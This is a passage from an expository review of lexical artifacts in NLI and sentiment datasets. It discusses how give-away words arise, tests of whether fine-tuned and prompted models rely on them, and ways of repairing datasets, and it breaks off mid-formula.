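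Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi with a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with a probability of (1 − α)/4 each. If α = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" therefore predicts the label, but the label does not depend on it, since changing "The pizza is delicious" to "The sushi is delicious" leaves the sentiment positive.

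A word can also affect the label without predicting it. The grammar can express a positive opinion with a plain verb ("is delicious") or with a negation ("isn't disappointing"). A negative opinion can likewise be "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences that have the plain verb, and β₋ the share of negative sentences that have it. If positive and negative sentences are equally common, the words have these probabilities:

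| β₊ | β₋ | p(positive\|delicious) | p(negative\|isn't) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both shares are 0.5, neither "delicious" nor "isn't" predicts anything. But changing "is" to "isn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", still reverses the sentiment.

Ordinary reviews are probably closest to the case where both shares are 0.9. "Delicious" then predicts a positive label because people say "is delicious" more often than "isn't disappointing", even if the data collection is unbiased. The grammar is a competency problem only if both shares are 0.5 and α is zero. A larger grammar has more probabilities that must balance, so Eisenstein expects real text almost never to meet the condition.

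Eisenstein would concentrate on words that predict a label without helping to determine it, because these correlations are more likely to break down on new text. A different group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, for example, but is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Word counts cannot distinguish these cases, and he concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task.

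The two positions overlap. Eisenstein agrees that a model which relies on negation being rare has not mastered the task, and Gardner and colleagues do not dispute that "amazing" is usually praise. Gardner and colleagues want to know whether a model can pass a test without combining words, which matters most for judging a benchmark. Eisenstein is more concerned with whether a cue will keep working on new text, which matters most for using the classifier.

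Eisenstein acknowledges a gap in his criterion. The label depends on "isn't" just as it depends on "delicious", so the criterion gives no reason to be more suspicious of negation than of adjectives. But the link between negation and contradiction was one of the discoveries that first drew attention to NLI artifacts.

### Words that a model has to read

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, address this gap by separating features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient. They use two probabilities from the study of causation:

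- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the word and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if a different word that fits the context took its place.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither the word nor the label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

In sentiment analysis, a director's name, such as Spielberg, has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. For negation in NLI, Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the contradictory hypothesis "The differential will not grow". "Not" has a high probability of necessity here, because removing it would remove the contradiction. Its probability of sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to a hypothesis does not generally produce a contradiction.

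Both probabilities are averages over many contexts, so individual examples can differ from them. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks "This will not work!", the pair is a contradiction with or without "not". A film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that under a strict reading all features might be spurious, since context can modify the effect of any word. This puts them formally close to Gardner and colleagues. The practical difference is that Joshi and colleagues want a model to ignore "Spielberg" but to read "not" and combine it with the other words.

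Their experiments on MultiNLI support the distinction. As an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of which were neutral. As a necessary feature, they used word overlap, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They trained RoBERTa-large on the biased data, then on subsamples in which the feature no longer predicted the label. They also measured how easily one can recover each feature from the network's internal representations. With subsampling, the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap stayed about the same, at 3.5 and 3.6. Removing information about overlap from the representations sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, whereas removing information about "!!" made little difference.

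Joshi and colleagues point out that the meaning of "not" affects the label in NLI, and that crowd workers also tend to negate the premise when they need a contradiction. Deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label because of the word's meaning. But this meaning doesn't make hypotheses with "not" contradictions more often than entailments. For example, "The man is not sleeping" is true of every photograph of a man who is awake. The surplus of contradictions comes from the workers' habit. The correlation between "not" and contradiction can therefore be an artifact even though a model must read the word to do the task.

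In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava treat negation in NLI as logically independent of the label, but regard sentiment words as legitimate clues because they express what the task measures. Their view of negation agrees with that of Joshi and colleagues only if "independent" means independent across all possible sentence pairs, since deleting "not" from a particular pair can change its label.

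Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 predictive word features from two collections of film reviews. They had a language model edit the reviews to remove a feature while preserving the sentiment, and BERT's predictions did not shift significantly for any of the 13. This fits their view of sentiment words, but it does not refute Gardner and colleagues. An edit that preserves the sentiment may replace "amazing" with another word of praise, so the result is little evidence of whether BERT would correctly classify a sarcastic review containing "amazing".

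### Knowledge about the world

A word can also predict the label because of a fact about the world. This is how a model without the premise can reject SPR's hypothesis "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues broke down their hypothesis-only results on SPR by the property that each hypothesis ascribes to a participant in an event:

| Property | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only network |
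|---|---|---|
| Aware of the event | 59.9% | 88.7% |
| Used in the event | 52.7% | 77.3% |
| Sentient | 76.3% | 94.4% |
| Moved | 93.2% | 93.5% |

Nouns probably help most with awareness and sentience because they often reveal whether the participant is a person. For "moved", always giving the more common answer is right 93.2% of the time, so nouns can't improve accuracy much.

Poliak and colleagues accept world knowledge as part of language understanding, so they distinguish such regularities from other dataset biases. They still want people to know which examples a model can solve using these regularities, because the others are more interesting as tests of inference. Schwartz and Stanovsky go further, arguing that models need such default knowledge because writers leave much of the context unstated.

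Poliak and colleagues cite a definition of entailment that would exclude these examples. Under this definition, from Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005), a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. "Experts were sentient" is then not an entailment, since experts are sentient regardless of the premise. SPR's labels do not follow this definition, so a model that never sees the premise can still predict the label from the meaning of "expert".

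Knowledge can help a model reconstruct the missing input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. Asking the models to reason before answering improved the score in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

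To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers sorted 180 written reasoning traces by strategy, and another checked a sample. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in meaning in 83% of cases when the model chose the right answer, compared with 9% when it was wrong. On MMLU, a benchmark of college-level subjects, the figures were 77% and 13%.

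These figures do not prove that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model might pick the right option from another cue and then invent a question to fit it, which would also produce more matches among the right answers. Balepur and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no guess reproduced the original wording exactly. The traces passed three checks of whether they fit the models' choices, but Balepur and colleagues treat them as only soft evidence of how the models chose.

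Naive Bayes cannot reconstruct a missing question from the answer options, because it has only the word counts from its training data. A high score on answer options alone is therefore stronger evidence of a wording artifact when it comes from naive Bayes than when it comes from a large language model. World knowledge may still contribute to the score, since the training labels can carry it. For example, a naive Bayes classifier trained on SPR could learn that statements about campaigns are often false.

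### How to judge a word

To judge a predictive word, one can ask whether changing it would change the correct label, whether it would still predict the label in text from another source, and whether it lets a model answer correctly without the skill the benchmark is supposed to test. Word counts can only partly answer these questions, so someone also has to read the examples.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. One can test this by taking about twenty examples that contain the word, replacing it with other words that fit, and having someone label the results without seeing the original labels.

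Existing data can provide some of these comparisons. Wang and Culotta searched for sentences with similar contexts but a different word in the same place. They matched a positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with a negative one beginning "it's rare to see a movie that". They also matched two positive phrases, one about the direction of Spielberg and the other about the direction of someone called Kevin. Two annotators who sorted sentiment and toxicity words into genuine and spurious agreed about 96% of the time. Agreement would probably be lower for NLI, where a word's effect depends on the premise.

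If removing or replacing a word leaves the label the same, the word's correlation with the label is an artifact. For example, "there" predicts entailment in GPT-4's hypotheses, but "There are people outdoors" and "People are outdoors" mean the same thing. A word may still be an artifact if the label changes. Given the premise about a man inspecting a uniform, "The man is sleeping" is a contradiction and "The man is standing" is not. The label depends on "sleeping" here, but that does not explain why 84% of the word's occurrences are in contradictions.

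One way to test a predictive word is to check whether it also matters in data from another source. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares how much weight a sentiment model gives each word in different collections of reviews. "Great" should matter in all of them, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. The comparison also flags legitimate words that belong to one subject, such as "delicious", which is rare in film reviews. The paper therefore replaces each flagged word with synonyms and removes it from the list of suspects if the model's accuracy hardly changes.

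Annotators then judged whether the 50 top-ranked suspects really determined the sentiment. For SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, only 4% of the suspects were shortcuts after the comparison between sources, and 32% after the synonym step. For Amazon kitchen reviews, the figure was 100% after either step, because the suspects were mostly brands and utensils. A word's absence from another source is therefore weak evidence that it is a shortcut. It is better to compare p(l|w) only for words that are common in both sources.

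A word that predicts the label in two datasets can still be an artifact. Román Jaimes notes that negation is a give-away in both SNLI and FEVER. Ravuru and Srivastava warn that datasets with similar annotation procedures often share artifacts. This makes MultiNLI a poor check on SNLI. A dataset such as MPE would be a more useful comparison, because nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a given label.

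Whether a predictive word is a legitimate clue also depends on what the benchmark's makers say it measures. In SPR, changing "campaign" to "experts" changes the correct label, and the fact behind that change holds in any text. "Campaign" is therefore a legitimate clue if SPR tests knowledge about people and things, but an artifact if SPR tests inference from a premise, because the word lets a model answer without using the premise.

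The table below applies the three questions to words discussed so far. The answers are judgements based on the examples, and other examples might change them.

| Word | Does the label depend on it? | Would the correlation hold elsewhere? | What would a model skip? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in film reviews | No | Not reliably | The opinion | Artifact |
| "There" in GPT-4's hypotheses | No | Only with similar writing habits | The premise | Artifact |
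| "Sleeping" in SNLI | Often | Only with similar captions and instructions | The premise | Artifact, though a model must read the word |
| "Campaign" in SPR | Yes | Yes | The premise | World knowledge, to report separately |
| "Amazing" in film reviews | Often | Usually | Negation and sarcasm | Depends on the purpose |

A company that sorts customer reviews has no reason to remove "amazing" as a clue that a review is positive. Someone who wants to test whether a model understands sarcasm needs enough negative reviews containing "amazing" that the word no longer predicts the label.

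## Testing whether a neural model relies on the words

If a word-counting classifier scores well on SNLI's hypotheses, the words carry information about the labels, but a model with access to both sentences may not use that information. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain give-away signs. Without the relevant context, the person has to rely on the signs, but with the full examples they may still learn to do the task properly.

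Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI twice, once on the hypotheses alone and once on both sentences. The hypothesis-only model labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly, and the full-input model labelled 91% correctly. Out of every 100 pairs, the full-input model must therefore have been right on at least 21 of the 30 that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, so it must use the premise on some of them. Accuracy cannot show whether the full-input model needed the premise for the pairs that both models got right.

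Deleting the premise and rerunning the full-input model does not show whether the model relies on the premise, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. If the predictions change, the model may have been relying on the premise, or it may behave oddly on an input unlike any it was trained on. The low scores of prompted models on *SEA-NLI* without the premise, for example, fit either explanation. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that keep the input complete.

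### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only fastText classifier labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it did not. They then trained three neural models on both the premise and the hypothesis and scored them on each part separately. The MultiNLI figures below are for the matched test set.

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard |
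|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts, because most of their success comes from easy examples. But easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set, so even a model that was equally accurate on easy and hard examples would get 67% of its correct answers from easy ones. DIIN got about 72% of its correct answers from them. A model that used only the cues fastText uses would get every hard example wrong, but DIIN got 72.7% of them right. DIIN's lead over DAM on MultiNLI is also much larger on hard examples (8.3 points) than on easy ones (2.3 points), so better cue-spotting doesn't fully explain that lead.

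A gap of 21 points remains between easy and hard examples on SNLI. Reliance on cues would produce such a gap, but the split exaggerates it. The hard examples are the ones fastText got wrong, so their hypotheses tend to point to a wrong label. A model that gives the cues some weight therefore gains accuracy on the easy examples, and scores lower on the hard ones than it would on examples with no cues.

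Hard examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to cues. Suppose a worker wrote a hypothesis to be neutral, but most annotators judged it an entailment. fastText would probably predict "neutral" from the wording, and the pair would count as hard because its label is debatable.

Two studies found many debatable labels among difficult examples. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered SNLI and MultiNLI with AFLite, a procedure that removes examples that are easy for a chosen model. Filtering with a stronger model left examples on which annotators had agreed less. *MERGE* (2025) examined the 30 NLI problems that every tested model got wrong and found high annotator disagreement on 66% of them. In one, the premise is that a man and a woman "sign copies of books for people", and the hypothesis is that two people are signing copies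 of their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote, but the premise doesn't establish that the book is their latest.

Strong models selected the examples in both studies, and examples that a strong model gets wrong are often debatable. fastText fails for a simpler reason, which is that it isn't given the premise. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) checked the labels of 527 SNLI test pairs by hand, including 176 hard ones. In the whole sample, 7% of entailment labels, 16% of contradiction labels and 2% of neutral labels were wrong, compared with 6%, 10% and 1% among the hard pairs. The kinds of inference were also similar. For example, 19% of the hard pairs required world knowledge, compared with 18% of the whole sample. The sample is too small to detect slight differences, and a label can be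 debatable without being wrong, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain much of a 21-point gap.

### Single-word probes

The split shows that something about the hypotheses affects the models, but not which words are responsible. Gardner and colleagues therefore gave trained models one word at a time, using ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT, for SNLI and RoBERTa-base for RTE. They entered each word once as the whole premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the whole hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the two probabilities that the model gave to the word's label.

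For each label, Gardner and colleagues compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores with the 50 words with the lowest, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 20 times. On SNLI, the high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They suggest that this is because RTE has about a hundredth of SNLI's data, though the two models also differ.

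Half of the inputs had the word in the premise, where SNLI words are almost uninformative about the label, so the averages may understate the effect of the same words in a hypothesis. However, real inputs contain more than one word, and Gardner and colleagues caution that a model may treat the word differently in context. For example, a model could favor contradiction when the input is only "nobody", but lose that preference when a premise makes the label clear.

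### A test set in which the cues cancel out

Niven and Kao used complete inputs and changed the test set so that the cues no longer helped. In one of their questions, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The model has to pick the statement that links the reason to the claim. The right option is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

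BERT-large reached 77% in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for people without training in the task. When Niven and Kao trained it on parts of the input, its best score was 71% with the two options alone, 75% with the options and the reason, and 73% with the options and the claim. They added the gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues account for the whole 77%. This sum is weak evidence, because each figure is the best of many unstable runs and the gain from adding the reason could come from real reasoning.

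Niven and Kao's second experiment is much more convincing. In each question, the wrong option and the reason together support the opposite claim, so they added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the other option marked as correct. In the enlarged test set, each option is right once and wrong once, so its words cannot predict the answer.

BERT, trained on the original questions, scored at most 53% on this test set, with a median of 50.5%. A model that chooses between the options without considering the claim makes the same choice in both copies, so it scores exactly 50%. BERT's result is so close to 50% that its 77% cannot have come from working out how the claim, the reason and the option fit together.

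Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This fairly describes BERT after training on these 1,210 questions, in which the options alone gave away many of the answers. It does not rule out that BERT could learn the task from better data. A model that followed the argument but missed the negation in the claim would also fail the test.

The well-known cue "not" explains only part of BERT's score. A rule based on "not" barely beats guessing on the original test set, so BERT must have found other cues in the options. Niven and Kao also report that, among the questions that were easy for each model, BERT relied less on "not" than the simpler models did. Given only the options, a simple model that represents a text by its word vectors averaged 57% and BERT averaged 66%, so BERT used cues that the simple model missed.

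### Editing the premise

For NLI, the most direct test keeps the hypothesis, with all its cues, and changes the premise so that a different label becomes correct. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by hand for 300 SNLI pairs. They chose pairs that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a full-input word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts.

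In one pair, the premise is that a girl in a pink hat is walking an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premise so that she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without knowing the old or intended labels. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

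The table gives the accuracy of the full-input RoBERTa on the edited pairs, with 50 pairs for each change of label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that did not use the premise would give the same answer as before and get almost none of these pairs right. The word-counting classifier, which also received both sentences, scored only 16%, so the edits did not simply introduce new words that gave away the new label.

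Srikanth and Rudinger ran a similar test on a task in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. They edited the hypothesis in 300 examples to reverse the effect of that sentence, and RoBERTa answered about 75% of the edited examples correctly. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

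RoBERTa's 73% on the edited pairs is still well below its 91% on the ordinary test set. The worst result is for neutral hypotheses that became entailments. RoBERTa may keep treating added details and purposes as signs of neutrality even when the new premise confirms them. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the weakness is real, although its cause is uncertain. Some of the edited scenes, such as oxen in the Sahara, are also unusual for SNLI, which could lower the score even if RoBERTa didn't rely on cues.

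### Swapping the premise

Editing by hand limits a study to a few hundred examples. Elazar and colleagues automated the editing by replacing each premise with a random one from another example. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled "neutral", so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They define a model's attentiveness as the share of these answers that change, and they averaged it over five random premises per example.

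The method only works if random pairs are neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each dataset and found that all 50 were neutral for MultiNLI and RTE. For SNLI, only 70% were, so they left it out. SNLI's captions often mention "a man" or "a woman", and the dataset treats both sentences in a pair as describing the same scene. A premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about a person hiking over rough ground.

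The attentiveness of fine-tuned models was between 97% and 100% on RTE, but between 47% and 82% on MultiNLI. The 47% comes from a model that had barely learned the task, with an accuracy of 61%, and the next lowest attentiveness was 64%. DeBERTa-large was 91% accurate on MultiNLI but kept its answer in almost a third of cases when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. In five of the six model families, the larger model was more accurate on MultiNLI than the smaller one but less attentive.

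Full-input models were sometimes attentive even on datasets with a strong partial-input baseline. On MultiNLI, hypothesis-only models reached 62%, and full-input models were inattentive. But on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model without the original passage scored up to 98.5%, while the attentiveness of full-input models was at least 97.6%. Because the answer still has to appear somewhere in the input, Elazar and colleagues inserted it into an unrelated passage. A model can find it there by looking for words that do not belong, so a high score on that task is weak evidence of whether a model will read a normal passage.

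High attentiveness does not prove understanding either. A model that predicts entailment whenever the two sentences share many words would pass the test, because random sentences rarely share many words. The test also covers only examples that the model did not already label "neutral".

### How the results fit together

RoBERTa-base did about equally well in both studies of changed premises. It gave the new label for 73% of the edited SNLI premises and changed its answer for 73% of the swapped MultiNLI premises. The studies appear to disagree because they tested different things. Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether the model can use the premise at all, and it scored far above a model that cannot. Elazar and colleagues tested whether it always uses the premise, which would require 100%, far more than it scored.

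The tests also differ in the evidence they give the model, because an edited premise supports a particular new label, while a swapped premise is unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose a model combines evidence from both sentences, and the words of a hypothesis favour contradiction over entailment by 5 to 1. If an edited premise favours entailment by 20 to 1, the model will favour entailment by 4 to 1. If a swapped premise favours neither label, the model will still choose contradiction unless it has learned that unrelated sentences are neutral. It has few chances to learn this from MultiNLI, because workers wrote nearly every hypothesis about its premise.

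This would also explain the other results. A single-word probe measures the preference a word creates without other evidence. On hard examples, the premise usually outweighs a misleading hypothesis, but not always. In Niven and Kao's task, BERT seems to have learned almost nothing from the claim, so the claim could not outweigh the options. Fine-tuned models therefore rely more on give-away words when the rest of the input is less clear or when the training data gave them less need to use it.

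### Testing one pattern at a time

None of these tests can show whether a model uses a particular pattern found in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns in MultiNLI separately on BERT and RoBERTa. A language model generated the patterns as short programs that return true or false for any sentence pair, and the researchers kept those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data.

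A simple first check uses examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label it predicts. If the model wrongly gives them that label more often than it does examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern. For "sleeping" in SNLI, one would count how often the model calls entailed and neutral hypotheses containing the word contradictions, and compare that with the rate for those without it. For all ten patterns, both models made this error more often when the pattern was present, but other properties of the examples could still be responsible.

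In the main test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how far the model's probability for the associated label fell. They counted the model as using a pattern if the average fall was more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level. The odds ratio in the table below is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it.

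| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
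| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The strength of a correlation did not predict its effect on the models. Word overlap has a much lower odds ratio than several of the negation patterns, but removing it made the largest difference. One likely reason is that it occurs in 88.5% of entailments.

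The result for the pattern with the highest odds ratio is inconclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise that it failed the test for both models, but they had only 27 edited pairs for it. The average fall of 7.4 points is almost the same as for negation in general, which passed with 421 pairs. By their own estimate, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the failure does not establish that models ignore a strong correlation. RoBERTa's result for the fourth pattern is better evidence of that, because the model's probabilities hardly changed.

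The edits are another weakness. Removing a negation without changing the label usually means rewriting part of the sentence, which may alter something else that the model uses. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them all at once, so the fall is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. A human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI pairs and found five whose meaning had become narrower or softer, for example because "never" had become "rarely". A good model should be less sure of a contradiction after such a change, so part of the fall may be correct behaviour.

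Even taken at face value, a fall of 7.9 points for negation is modest. BERT and RoBERTa rely on negation to some extent, but a model that relied on it alone would change its answer whenever the negation was removed.

### Prompted language models

A fine-tuned BERT learns the benchmark's give-away words from hundreds of thousands of its labelled pairs. Current language models usually answer from a prompt with few or no examples. Their training data may have included the benchmark, but nobody has trained them specifically to reproduce its labels.

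Elazar and colleagues found that adding even a few examples to the prompt can change a model's attentiveness. With no examples, GPT-3 had an attentiveness of 93% and an accuracy of 54% on MultiNLI. With one example per label, attentiveness fell to 66% and accuracy rose to 75%. With three per label, they were 62% and 77%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark. Alternatively, the examples may push the model towards giving definite answers. The attentiveness of Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on many tasks, was about 99% both with no examples and with one per label.

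Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide the best evidence on newer models. They removed all nouns from both sentences in each pair and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. A model that falls from 80% to 60% accuracy, with chance at 33.3%, keeps 57% of its above-chance accuracy. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, which has fewer cues.

| Model | Kept on MultiNLI | Kept on ANLI |
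|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

Every model that answered directly kept much more of its accuracy on MultiNLI, whether or not it was fine-tuned for the task. The two OLMo models kept almost the same share of their accuracy, though they differ greatly in size.

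Memorisation could produce this pattern, since MultiNLI is old and widely available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's training data for the text of both benchmarks. They found premises from 72% of the examples in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MultiNLI, the opposite of what memorisation would require. When nouns were removed, accuracy held up no better on examples whose premises were in the training data than on the others.

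Reliance on cues fits the results better. For the three language models that kept the most accuracy on MultiNLI, removing nouns lowered accuracy less on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed function words, which include many of the known cues, accuracy fell more on these examples. They then repeated the test on the new pairs they had built from recent Wikipedia text, which no model could have memorised. Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on pairs in MultiNLI's style than on pairs without the usual cues. Without function words, the pattern again reversed.

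This shows that prompted models can use such cues without training on the dataset, but not how much they use them when the sentences are intact. A model that cannot tell who is doing what has little except the remaining words to go on, much like a model given an unrelated premise. Models can also handle damaged input well without such cues. They did so on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark without hypothesis cues, because they could answer many of the questions from general biomedical knowledge.

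Other recent work on language models concerns word overlap between two sentences, which is a different shortcut from a give-away word. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested seven models on inferences from metaphorical sentences, then replaced the metaphors with literal paraphrases. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 92.1% to 85.9%, although the literal versions should have been easier. Most of the original datasets consist of sentence pairs that differ in only a few words, and the paraphrases removed much of this overlap. On the one dataset with naturally written text, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some errors may come from changes in meaning.

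Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the models' internal representation of a sentence with those of a paraphrase in different words and a sentence with similar words but another meaning. At every depth, the models sometimes placed the original sentence closer to the one with similar words than to the paraphrase. Instruction tuning reduced these errors in the later layers but did not eliminate them. This is only indirect evidence about NLI, because the study measures how similar the representations are, and a model can still choose the right label when two representations are close.

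We know the least about models that reason before they answer. Grok 4.7 was the only one in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, and the only model that kept a similar share of its accuracy on both benchmarks. With 400 examples per task, the margin of error for each share is more than ten points. Grok 4.7's accuracy on intact MultiNLI pairs was only 72%, compared with 89% for OLMo 3 32B, so the small difference between benchmarks may partly reflect how it interprets MultiNLI's labels. Testing several reasoning models on swapped or edited premises would be better, because the models would receive complete sentences.

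## Repairing the dataset or the training, and checking the repair

The obvious way to disarm a give-away word is to delete the examples that make it one. If "no" occurs mostly in contradictions, one could delete every contradiction that contains it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that this creates a new artifact, because the remaining examples with "no" are mostly entailments and neutral pairs. Invented counts show the effect:

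| Label of hypotheses with "no" | Original data | All contradictions with "no" deleted | 50 contradictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neutral | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Contradiction | 900 | 0 | 50 |
| p(contradiction\|no) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |

After the full deletion, a naive Bayes classifier would treat "no" as strong evidence against contradiction. Keeping 50 contradictions removes the cue, but still requires deleting 850 of the 1,000 examples.

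Deletion can do even more harm on real data. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 contradictions with "nobody" in SNLI's training set and only 13 examples with another label. Balancing the word by deletion would leave about 20 of these 2,381 examples, too few to teach a model much about how the word affects a sentence. Deletion also removes good examples of inference. "Animal" gives away entailment in SNLI, but the same examples teach a model that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the words across the labels instead of eliminating them.

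### Filtering with a model

Filtering goes further than deleting a single word, because it targets any pattern that a chosen model can exploit. Researchers train the model on part of the data, remove the examples from the rest that it classifies easily, and repeat the process with different splits.

This can work well against single words. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier project had selected because a model's confidence in the right label fluctuated during training. They balanced the labels and compared the subset with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words in the subset were significantly associated with one label, and the reduction included weak associations as well as extreme ones.

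However, removing every example a word classifier gets right repeats the mistake made with "no". In the examples that remain, the words point to a wrong label. Anyone with the classifier could rule out its answer, guess between the other two labels and be right half the time.

*SEA-NLI*, the dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, used a filter of this kind to remove pairs that either a bag-of-words logistic regression or the neural model DeBERTa labelled correctly. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs, which were then filtered again, for four rounds in total. Only 2.07% of the 23,712 original candidates survived the first round. Human annotators later changed 8.89% of the labels, which would have weakened any reversed cues but not necessarily removed them.

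Schwartz and Stanovsky describe filtering as an arms race, in which stronger models keep solving datasets filtered using weaker models. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, a filtered benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, and from 47% to 93% on its successor, HellaSWAG. The stronger models may have found leftover cues, or they may have been better at the task.

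### Edits that change the label

An editor can add examples instead of removing them, by making a small change to an existing example and labeling the result. Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits remove a single-word artifact in a task with two equally common labels.

Let p be the share of a word's occurrences that are positive in the original data, and s the probability that an edit changes the label. Let a be the share of the word's occurrences in the edited texts that the editor added. Suppose that these quantities are independent, and that texts without the word are equally often positive and negative. The positive share in the edited texts is then:

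1/2 + (1 − a) × (1 − 2s) × (p − 1/2)

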